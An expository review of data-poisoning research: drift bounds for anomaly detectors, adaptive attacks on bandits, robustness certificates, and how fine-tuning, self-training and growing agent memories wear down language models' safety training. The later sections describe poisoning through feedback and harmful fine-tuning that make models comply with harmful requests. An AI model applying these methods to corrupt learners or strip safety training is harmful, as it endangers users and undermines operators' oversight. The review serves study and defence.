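In practice, most data come from honest users. Suppose that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability v, and that the honest points average out at the original centre. Let t count all arriving points, honest and hostile. For a detector with a fixed memory, the expected drift changes at each arrival by

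$$E(D_{t+1}) - E(D_t) = \frac{v}{n} - \frac{1-v}{n}\,E(D_t).$$

The attacker's push, v/n, is constant. The pull of the honest data grows with the distance that the centre has moved, which is a case of mean reversion. The two balance when the drift reaches v/(1 − v), and the full solution is

$$E(D_t) = \frac{v}{1-v}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{t}\right].$$

However long the attack lasts, an attacker with a 5% share can push the expected drift to at most 0.053 radii, and one with a 20% share to at most 0.25. Adapting no longer helps much, since an attacker with a 5% share who keeps sending the same point reaches 0.050.

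The ceiling comes from the honest data, not the fixed memory. A detector that keeps all past data and receives the same mixture has the same ceiling on its expected drift, but approaches it more slowly.

However, the ceiling applies only to the average outcome, and a guarantee must also cover outcomes worse than average. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. With n = 1,000 and v = 0.05, their formula allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii after the drift has levelled off, almost half the ceiling. Over a million arrivals, the centre's displacement is likely to rise well above 0.053 radii at some point, so a tolerance limit L just above the ceiling would give little protection. A longer memory makes these fluctuations smaller.

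### The runaway and the cap on false alarms

The ceiling also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, which may not stay true. The accepted region moves with the centre, so honest points on the side away from A start to fall outside it. The detector flags these points and doesn't learn from them, even though they would have pulled the centre back the most.

The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises. If v is 5% and the detector rejects half of the honest points, attack points make up about 9.5% of what it learns from. The centre moves further, the detector rejects more honest points, and the drift can reinforce itself. In the worst case the detector rejects all honest data, and each attack point moves the centre by a full 1/n again, as if the attacker were the only user.

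Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a cap on false alarms. The operator sets a maximum α for the share of honest points that the detector flags. If the rate goes above α, the operator treats this as a sign of attack and resets the detector to a safe earlier state. The expected drift then satisfies

$$E(D_t) \le \frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

When α = 0, this is the earlier ceiling, v/(1 − v). For an attacker with a 5% share, a cap of 0.5% raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and a cap of 1% raises it to 0.063. Dropping the unrealistic assumption therefore raises the ceiling only slightly, provided that somebody enforces the cap.

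The proof requires honest data to be symmetric around the original centre along the line of attack, because otherwise a reset could itself push the centre towards A. Real data may not be symmetric, although the bound fitted well in Kloft and Laskov's experiments.

If α is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep switching off the learning, but if it is too high, an attack can proceed without switching it off. The operator also needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from new data, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough for that estimate.

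### The same start, three different ends

The table compares the three laws for n = 1,000, with v = 0.05 in the last column. The first two laws count attack points and the third counts all arrivals, so comparing them fairly requires a conversion. At a 5% share, five attack points correspond to about 100 arrivals.

| Attack points | All arrivals if v = 5% | Drift if the detector keeps all data | Drift with fixed memory | Drift with fixed memory and v = 5% |
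|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 2.4 | 10 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 6.9 | 1,000 | 0.053 |

A straight line through the first row predicts a drift of about 10 radii after 10,000 attack points. This prediction is correct for the detector with a fixed memory under full attack. It is about four times too high for the detector that keeps all its data, and about 190 times too high when the attacker has only a 5% share.

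Better measurement would help little, because testers would have to measure D to within about a quarter of one percent to separate the first two laws after five attack points. The curves become easy to tell apart only when the record is long compared with the learner's memory. The third curve starts to bend after roughly n arrivals, and the first only after hundreds of attack points.

Somebody who knows the update rule and the attacker's share of the traffic can tell how the drift will develop without waiting to see it. If the detector forgets old points, the first law doesn't apply. If the attacker can't supply more than 5% of the traffic, the drift will level off at a value that can be calculated in advance. An early slope gives an estimate of the memory length, because each attack point adds about 1/n to the drift, but it can't show whether the drift will slow down, continue or stop.

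### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tried the attack on ten days of real requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. For the malicious requests, they used 20 classes of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems.

In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector started from 250 training points, used a radius that gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and always dropped the stored point nearest to the new one. The attack worked for all 20 classes. The attacker had to replace 2% to 35% of the training points, which took 5 to about 88 requests.

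The centre moved about half as fast as the i/n law predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to approximations they had to make. An attacker can't send an arbitrary list of numbers to a web server, so they built each attack point from pieces of ordinary requests. An attacker could hide these pieces in a part of the message that the server ignores.

The paper presents the result as confirmation that linear drift can happen with real data, but notes that the logarithmic bound is almost a straight line over the range tested. At the top of that range, where i/n is 0.35, the logarithmic law gives 0.30 and the linear law 0.35. The two laws differ from each other much less than either differs from the measured drift, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them. It does show that the attack is practical. The case for linear drift over long runs rests on the proof and on the simulations, which continued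 until i/n reached 5, where the logarithmic law gives only 1.8.

A second set of experiments tested the ceiling, this time with 1,000 training points. The malicious requests lay close to the edge of the accepted region, so the centre had to move by only 0.058 to 0.179 radii to let them in. Solving v/(1 − v) = D for v gives the smallest share that an attacker needs:

$$v_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D}{1+D}$$

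This came to between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the attack.

Kloft and Laskov then simulated the easiest and the hardest case. In the hardest, the attacker was predicted to need 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack succeeded with 16% but failed with 14%. In the easiest, the prediction was 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% but failed with 4.5%. These runs lasted about ten times the detector's memory, long enough for the drift to level off, so they are better evidence about the long run than the first experiment. Supplying 5% to 15% of the traffic would be much harder on a busy website than on a quiet one.

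A long memory also adds little protection over such short distances. With n = 1,000 and a tolerance limit of 0.18 radii, an attacker who controls all the data needs 180 points against a detector with a fixed memory and 198 against one that never forgets. If the limit were 3 radii, the figures would be 3,000 and about 19,000, because the number of points needed against a detector that never forgets grows exponentially with distance.

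### The boiling frog

Under all three laws, extending a line through the first few measurements either predicts the later drift correctly or overestimates it, because the attacker pushes as hard as possible from the start. If the attacker holds back at first, the same method can greatly underestimate the drift.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies such attacks on a more complicated detector, which monitors traffic across a whole network. It uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the main directions in which data vary, and flags traffic that these directions can't explain. The attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, to one route. The detector learns to treat large swings on this route as normal, so it then misses the real attack.

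In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week as the detector retrains. Nelson describes tests on data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 nodes and 15 links, in which the amount of chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. With growth of 5% or 15%, the share of attacks that the detector missed rose significantly within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

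A short test would reveal little. If the amount of chaff grows by 15% a week, it doubles in five weeks, but at 1% a week it takes 70. After four weeks, the slowest attacker is sending only 4% more chaff than at the start. A line fitted to that month would mostly reflect the schedule the attacker chose, which the attacker can change at any time.

The damage from poisoning also depends on the learner. Rubinstein and colleagues built a detector called Antidote, which uses a version of the same method that is less sensitive to extreme values. Nelson found that a one-off attack with 10% chaff made the ordinary detector much less accurate and Antidote only slightly less accurate. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural-network detectors that keep learning from data on industrial equipment. Attackers could poison these detectors too, but the detectors seemed more robust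 than those in other fields.

### What fails for a language model

The growth laws depend on a known update rule. Each accepted point moves the centre by at most r/n, so counting points is enough to bound the drift. Nobody has a comparable bound on the effect of a conversation that changes a language model's weights, or of a note in its memory store. A note might have no effect, or it might change the answer to every later request.

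An attacker who controls a small share of the data can still do a lot of damage if nothing limits the influence of each example. With a 1% share, the attacker can't make the expected drift of a running average exceed about 0.01 radii. But Nelson found that controlling 1% of the training messages, 101 emails, was enough to make the spam filter SpamBayes unusable. SpamBayes is a simple program that keeps scores for individual words, so this ceiling can fail even for learners much simpler than a language model.

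The ceiling also needs a **fixed centre for honest data**. If honest points come to average μ radii from the original centre, in the direction of the attack, the expected drift levels off at

$$\mu + \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The honest users' contribution can easily be the larger one, as with the truthful security professionals in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's thought experiment.

It gets worse if honest data follow the learner. People ask an assistant for more of what it has recently been willing to do, and an agent that learns from its own past work supplies some of its own data. Suppose that the honest average moves by a fraction k of whatever drift has already happened. The ceiling becomes

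$$\frac{v}{(1-v)(1-k)}.$$

For a 5% attacker and k = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.53 radii, ten times the original. At k = 1 there is no ceiling, because the honest data no longer pull the centre back. Testers could in principle estimate k by checking whether users' requests change after the system changes, but a short record with little drift would contain hardly any information about k.

The attacker's share is hard to estimate. The operator of a shared model might be able to argue that hostile users produce less than 1% of its training data. But if a personal assistant has its own memory store, and most of what it saves in a week comes from one malicious website, v for that store is close to 1 and the honest data offer little protection.

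Finally, the detector has only **one dimension of harm**. The attacker wants it to accept A, and D measures progress towards that. The ceiling v/(1 − v) holds for any other target, because the accepted region is a ball and therefore symmetric in every direction. A language model can become worse in many ways, and nothing suggests that they are equally easy to bring about. A bound on how far the weights have moved wouldn't solve this unless somebody could also show how much each behaviour can change within that bound.

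## Attackers who adapt, and certificates against them

An adaptive attacker who supplied all the data to a running average did far better than one who fixed the poison in advance, but adapting hardly helped when the attacker supplied only 5% of the data. Other learners are easier to exploit, because a few well-timed inputs can push them into a bad state or because their choices determine what data they see next. Researchers have also proved limits on the damage that any adaptive strategy can do to some simple learners.

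### Adding to bad luck

Suppose that one in a thousand randomly drawn training sets would produce a model that fails in a particular way. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that an attacker can make this failure almost certain by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples. The replacements can all have correct labels, and the attacker chooses them as the data arrive, without knowing what will come next.

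Coin tosses show why so few changes are enough. A million fair tosses give about 500,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 500, so the chance of at least 501,000 heads is only about 2.3%. An attacker who turns 2,000 tails into heads raises that chance to about 98% by changing 0.2% of the tosses. Random variation grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so changing a small fraction of them can turn most sequences into an unlucky one.

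Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) had already proved a similar result in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* for an attacker who sees the whole training set before changing anything. The newer attack doesn't require seeing the whole set first, so it also threatens a system that is still learning.

Both proofs assume that the examples are independent and that the attacker can replace any of them. Neither assumption quite holds for a chatbot, because its users react to what it does and can't rewrite each other's messages. Still, the proofs show that a little tampering can make failure nearly certain even when the forecast is reassuring.

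### Poisoning as a control problem

Engineers who steer a rocket or run a chemical plant have to choose a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe an attacker's problem in the same way. At each step an honest data point $z_t$ arrives, and the attacker may replace it with another point, $a_t$. The learner then updates its parameters θ by a known rule:

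$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

The state is what the attacker can see before acting, namely the learner's current parameters and the incoming point. The action is the choice of $a_t$. Each step has a cost,

$$g_t = w\, g_{\text{model}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{change}}(z_t, a_t),$$

where the first term measures how far the learner still is from what the attacker wants, the second measures how much the attacker altered the data, and w sets their relative importance. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total cost, with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones.

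The attacker doesn't know what honest data will arrive, but can estimate it from the data so far. It uses that estimate to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Zhang and colleagues prove that relying on an estimate makes the attack less effective by an amount at most proportional to the estimate's error, so the disadvantage shrinks as the attacker observes more data.

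In one simulation, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, starting from −2 and +2. Without an attack, the data would have moved them to −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total the attacker was trying to minimize was 3,643 with no attack. A greedy attacker, who considered only the current step, reduced it to 3,372. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead reduced it to 1,265, and one who knew all the future data reduced it only slightly further, to 1,256. Greedy attacks also achieved little on all ten real datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried. A tester who simulated only greedy attackers would have concluded that these learners were nearly immune.

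*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) also found that attacks designed for a stream of data did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order of arrival.

The planners made large changes at first, accepting a high immediate penalty to move the learner quickly, and then held it in place with small ones. Drift under such an attack is steep early on and then levels off. In the "boiling frog" attacks on network monitors, drift started slowly and then sped up, because a sudden change would have exposed the attacker. Either plan can be good, depending on what the attacker wants to avoid. Testers who fit a curve to early drift are therefore partly measuring the attacker's preferences, which they can't observe and which may change.

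### Steering a learner that makes choices

A running average receives honest data no matter what it does, but many systems learn only about the options they choose. The standard model of such systems is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner has K options with unknown average rewards, picks one in each round, and sees only the reward for that option. News sites and advertisers use bandit algorithms to decide what to show. Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, which is the reward they lose compared with always choosing the best option.

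One common algorithm, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Another, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average reward of option i so far, $N_i$ is how often the learner has tried it, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Over H rounds, both algorithms choose inferior options only about log H times in total, if ε-greedy explores less and less as it goes on.

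This efficiency lets an attacker mislead them with little interference. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can alter the reward before it reaches the learner. The attacker wants the learner to keep choosing a particular inferior option, the target. It leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers the reward for any other choice enough to make that option look worse than the target. The learner then treats the good options as bad ones and tries them only about log H times, so the attacker rarely has to act. The total change to the rewards grows only like log H, yet the learner chooses the target in nearly all H rounds.

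In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy chose the worse one in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 with one. UCB chose it in 156 of 10 million rounds without an attack and in all but 2 with one. Most of the effort of attacking UCB came near the start.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack on UCB that changes the rewards even less, by a total that grows like the square root of log H, and proves that no attack can do much better. Learners designed for hostile environments are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer any algorithm whose average regret would otherwise vanish, using a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

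These results undermine the inference that a system is safe because its operator has seen little attack traffic. In the UCB simulation, the attacker altered at most two rewards in 10 million rounds, yet the learner was wrong practically all the time. An operator who audited a random 1% of the log would have about a 2% chance of finding either altered reward.

When the attacker supplied only a small share of the data, the running average's expected drift had a low upper bound because honest data kept pulling the average back. Here the learner has stopped choosing the option whose honest rewards would correct it. An assistant that learns from reactions to its own answers could have the same problem. If early hostile ratings teach it to stop giving a certain kind of refusal, it will get no more ratings of that refusal, including favourable ones.

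A long horizon H hardly raises the penalty either. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles log H and raises its square root by only 41%.

The attack does assume a lot of access. In Jun and colleagues' model, the attacker sits between the world and the learner and can change a reward by any amount. A user with a thumbs-up button can do much less, and Jun and colleagues note that bounded rewards need a separate analysis.

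### Learners that tolerate corruption

The obvious defence is to stop a few early observations from determining what the learner concludes. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, run several copies of a learner side by side, some fast and some slow. The fast copies are easy to mislead. The slow ones receive only a small random sample of the rounds, and so only a small part of the corruption, and they can overrule the fast ones. The regret grows in proportion to C, the total amount by which the attacker changed the rewards. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that some such growth is unavoidable for any learner that performs optimally on clean data.

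In their bound, C multiplies the regret that the learner would have had anyway. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this to a sum:

$$\text{regret} \le O(KC) + \tilde{O}\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option i is than the best one, the sum covers only the inferior options, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The algorithm works in periods of increasing length. It never permanently rules out an option, and in each period it relies only on data from the previous one. Early corruption can therefore do only limited damage in later periods.

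Neither algorithm needs the value of C in advance, but the operator needs it to work out what the bound guarantees, and the feedback doesn't show which rewards were falsified. If attackers control a steady share v of the feedback and rewards lie between 0 and 1, C can be as large as vH. The bound on the average loss per round is then of order Kv, which doesn't shrink however long the system runs. With 10 options and a 1% share, Kv is 10%, before any constant factor.

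Both papers assume that the attacker alters the rewards before seeing which option the learner picks in that round, so random choices offer some protection. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies a stronger attacker, who acts after seeing the choice. If there are K options and the learner knows the attacker's total budget C, the damage is about K times what the weaker attacker could do with the same budget. If the learner doesn't know C, the paper's best bound that adds the damage as a separate term grows with the square of C. The paper also adapts a general trade-off from earlier work. If a learner's regret is R without an attack, some attack with a budget of order R can ruin it, so a learner with lower regret on clean data can be ruined with a smaller budget.

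The table shows how fast the budget must grow for an attacker to make the learner lose a fixed share of the available reward. It leaves out constant factors, so only the growth along each row is meaningful.

| Learner | When the attacker acts | Budget grows like | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | After seeing the choice | √(log H) | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| ε-greedy | After seeing the choice | log H | 6.9 | 14 |
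| Wang and colleagues, budget unknown | After seeing the choice | √H | 32 | 1,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Before seeing the choice | H | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

### How a certificate works

A certificate is a proven upper bound on how far any attacker within stated limits can move a learner. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed what they believe is the first general method for computing certificates against adaptive attackers.

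The learner updates its parameters with one data point at a time. With probability v, the attacker chooses the point from a fixed set of allowed points. Otherwise, the point comes from an honest source that doesn't change. The attacker may know everything, including the learner's parameters and full history. The certificate gives an upper bound on the long-run average of a harm score ℓ(θ), such as the learner's error rate, that the attacker wants to maximise.

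Finding the attacker's best strategy directly would mean working out a response to every possible state of the learner. Bose and colleagues avoid this by using duality, which replaces a hard search for the maximum with an easier search for an upper bound. They choose a function λ that assigns a number to every state. They then find the largest value B that the following sum can take, over all states and all allowed attack points:

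$$\ell(\theta) + E[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)$$

Here θ′ is the state after one more update. The function λ acts as a measure of how much future harm a state makes possible. If the attacker does little harm now to reach a more vulnerable state, λ rises and the sum includes that rise immediately, so planning ahead can't beat the bound.

Adding up the sum over H steps makes all the λ terms cancel except the first and the last:

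$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} E[\ell(\theta_t)] \le B + \frac{\lambda(\theta_0) - E[\lambda(\theta_H)]}{H}$$

If λ is bounded, the last term goes to zero as H grows, which leaves B as a bound on the long-run average. Checking a single step for every possible state therefore covers an unlimited number of steps.

The running average gives a simple example. Let D be its drift in radii, with honest points averaging 0 and attack points at most 1. In a detector with a memory of n points, D changes by (z − D)/n when a point z arrives. Take D as the harm score and set λ = nD. On average λ changes by at most v − D in a step, so adding the harm score D gives B = v. An attacker with a 5% share can't push the average drift above 0.05 radii in the long run, and one who always sends the same point at distance 1 reaches exactly that limit, so the certificate is tight.

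If the allowed region moves with the centre, as it did for Kloft and Laskov's detector, the same argument with λ = nD/(1 − v) gives a ceiling of v/(1 − v). They found the same ceiling by solving the equation for the drift. The certificate method doesn't require solving for the whole path, so it is useful for learners whose paths we can't write down.

In more realistic cases the right λ isn't obvious. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which turns the search into a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Any λ gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes it loose. For classifiers they also need approximations, which can loosen the bound further.

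The certificate limits an average, so it doesn't rule out periods of high harm. Suppose the harm score is never negative, the certificate is 0.1 and the tolerance limit L is 0.5. The system could still be at or over the limit up to a fifth of the time. Guaranteeing that the drift stays below L all the way to the horizon requires a stronger result.

### Designing and testing a certified learner

A certificate can also help in choosing the learner's settings. Bose and colleagues minimise

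$$\text{loss on clean data} + \kappa \times \text{certificate},$$

where κ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for robustness. Since the real data aren't available in advance, they average this over similar tasks. To prepare a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, for instance, they chose its learning rate and its regularisation (a pull towards small parameters) using other pairs of digits, such as fours and nines.

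They computed certificates for attacker's shares from 1% to 5% on three image collections and on HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of chatbot answers. The HelpSteer test is the closest to a language model's values, because developers use such ratings to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. However, the learner was only a linear formula that predicted a helpfulness or correctness rating from 30 numbers. They produced those numbers by running each prompt and answer through a frozen language model, BERT, and reducing its output to 30 dimensions. The certificate covers the formula, but not a chatbot trained to score well on it.

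To see how tight the certificates were, the researchers attacked the learners in several ways. The true worst case lies between the damage from the best attack and the limit given by the certificate. No attack exceeded that limit, and settings with poor certificates were also more vulnerable to the attacks, so the certificates were at least useful for comparing learners. The paper shows the gaps between attack damage and certificate only as curves.

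Part of the gap may come from weak attacks. Some of the attacks flipped labels, and the others followed the immediate gradient of the harm score, much like the greedy attackers that did badly against Zhang and colleagues' learners. An attacker who planned ahead might have come closer to the certificate, which would mean the certificates are tighter than they look.

### Systems that learned from the public

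Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day of its 2016 launch and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. The company had tested Tay beforehand and had been encouraged by XiaoIce, its chatbot with some 40 million users in China, but Microsoft did not foresee from either what a hostile group would do. Tay is weak evidence about rates of drift, because some of its worst posts came from a feature that just repeated what people typed.

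Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it released to the US public in August 2022. It collected conversations and feedback for later training instead of letting the system learn live. Its researchers also studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. The methods that worked best judged users by their behaviour across many messages, since a troll tends to misbehave repeatedly. This is a good defence against the trolls it was designed for, but an adaptive attacker could build up a good record first or spread the attack over many accounts.

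In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. They found that a few hundred interactions could make a language model with 7 billion parameters repeat invented facts, produce false financial news or write insecure code. The effects appeared with two training methods. The model itself wrote every answer, so checking that the training text is genuine would not have stopped the attack.

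To find out how much this kind of training can change, the researchers also put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. When they poisoned 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the false answer on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so an operator who monitored only general ability would have missed the change.

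A 10% share is far more than one person would have in a popular product. The experiments also used a fixed batch of simulated feedback, so they don't show how the effect would build up over many rounds of training. But Hillel and colleagues point to findings by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that also holds for feedback, adding a million honest users won't dilute the attack the way it would in a running average.

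### What a certificate for a language model would need

A trend fitted to past drift reflects only the attackers the agent has already faced, but a certificate also covers strategies nobody has tried yet, such as waiting quietly for a year, provided they stay within the certificate's limits. A certificate can also be ready before release because it is derived from the learning rule rather than from observed drift.

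Nobody has produced a useful certificate for the values of a large model. A trivial one always exists, which is that the model will comply with at most 100% of harmful requests. The calculation for a useful certificate has to cover every state the learner could reach, and a language model has billions of parameters whose updates follow no simple formula. There is also no usable formula for ℓ, the harm that a given set of weights would do. Testers can estimate ℓ by asking the model questions, but the proof needs its value in states that no model has ever been in.

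The assumptions about data are just as hard to meet. Bose and colleagues assume the attacker's data points stay within a ball, which works for lists of numbers, but no comparable boundary separates harmless conversations from harmful ones. They also assume that the source of honest data stays the same, whereas a chatbot's users change over time. Another problem is that harmful fine-tuning can undo safety training with even a small set of examples.

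Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. They suggest that AI could help find better functions λ, because AI systems have already discovered Lyapunov functions, which engineers use in a similar way to prove that a machine is stable. A better λ would tighten the bound, but somebody would still have to define the harm score and decide what an attacker is allowed to send.

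## What gradual fine-tuning does to a language model's safety training

Without a useful certificate for a language model's values, forecasts of their drift have to rely on experiments. Forecasters most need these experiments to show how fast safety falls as training accumulates, and whether the fall speeds up, slows down or stops. Researchers have found steady declines, sharp changes that level off, and flat stretches that end in a sudden collapse.

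### Ten examples for twenty cents

In 2023, OpenAI started letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Afterwards it complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds not in the ten examples. Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, also lost most of its safety training after fine-tuning on at most 100 examples, whereas developers typically use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

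Harmless data also weakened safety training, though to a lesser extent. The researchers fine-tuned both models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and both became more willing to help with harmful requests. They suggested that the model might forget its earlier training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with learning to refuse. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama-2 and Mistral models also became less safe after training on harmless maths, sentiment and code data, and that mixing in harmful examples made them worse still.

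These are mostly before-and-after comparisons. They show that a small amount of training can be enough, but two points fit any curve.

### Why the first words of a reply matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed an explanation for this fragility. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in their test. To test how much of the model's safety came from those openings, they made a version of Llama without safety training start every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Even without safety training, a model has learned from ordinary text that a sentence starting this way usually continues as a refusal.

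Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by changing only how a reply starts. In a token-by-token comparison, models with and without safety training differed mostly in the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed those tokens the most. Penalising changes to these tokens made the fine-tuning less damaging, which is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison alone.

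Suppose a model always picks its most probable opening. Training could lower the probability of a refusal from 99% to 51% without changing any answers, and then one more small update would turn the refusal into compliance. A tester who counts refusals would see the refusal rate stay flat and then drop suddenly, even though the probability of refusing had been falling all along.

Testers with access to a model's token probabilities can track its confidence in the tokens that start a safe reply. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's average confidence in those tokens and its safety rate both fell from one pass through the data to the next. Because they fell together, the experiment doesn't establish that a drop in confidence would give early warning of a drop in safety.

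The first few tokens may not fully explain why fine-tuning weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations, including that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it. If so, a large drift score for refusals may reflect a change in how the model uses that information rather than a loss of the information.

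Another idea is that harmless examples do damage only when they push the weights in the opposite direction to safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training. In one condition, this lowered attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, from 83% to 54.2%. But attack success stayed above 52% in every condition, so an operator who selects harmless training data this way should still expect a lot of drift.

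### Self-training: a steady decline

Shao and colleagues ran the experiment whose results come closest to a straight line. Besides agents with growing memories, they studied models that change their own weights with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. A Python interpreter checks the answers, and the training uses no outside data.

The researchers tested four such models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after self-training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. On SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests, it fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

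Two of the models were built for coding, and they also received 160 requests for malicious software. The smaller one refused 31.3% of these before self-training and 0.6% afterwards, while the larger one refused 32.5% before and 5.0% afterwards. The smaller model's drift score was 7 points on HarmBench but almost 31 points on malicious code. Because its self-training consisted of coding problems, a tester might have guessed which behaviour would degrade most, but a general safety test would have been a poor guide to how much.

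To track how safety declined, Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety fell steadily throughout, and they conclude that each step adds a little more damage.

The data can support a downward trend, but they are weaker evidence that the trend is linear. If these models lost about as much safety as the four above, their scores fell by less than half a point between tests, well below the standard error of about 2.4 points for a single HarmBench score. The published curves are also smoothed, which would make any small jumps look gradual. These models had relatively little safety to lose, since they already gave unsafe answers to about a third of the requests before self-training began. A well-trained assistant that starts near 100% safe might follow a different curve.

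### Growing memories: a jump, then a plateau

The curve has a different shape when an agent's weights stay fixed and only its memory grows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory of their own past work, all on harmless tasks such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator. Before acting on each new task, the agent retrieved and read the three most relevant memories. The table shows attack success before and after the agents built up a memory. BrowserART has 100 harmful web tasks, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657, and SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous household tasks.

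| Model | BrowserART (%) | Agent-SafetyBench (%) | SafeAgentBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
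| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so its scores have a standard error of up to 5 points, and the consistent rise across models is more convincing than any single result.

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent with a growing memory but did not establish whether the extra text alone had weakened its refusals. Zhao and colleagues checked for this effect by removing the memories and expanding the agent's general instructions until the prompt was as long as before. In a version of the experiment where memory grew as the agent worked, the attack success rate for GPT-4o on BrowserART was 37% with no memory, 51% with memories and 38% with the padded instructions. The other models showed much the same pattern,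 so the effect came mostly from the content of the memories rather than their length.

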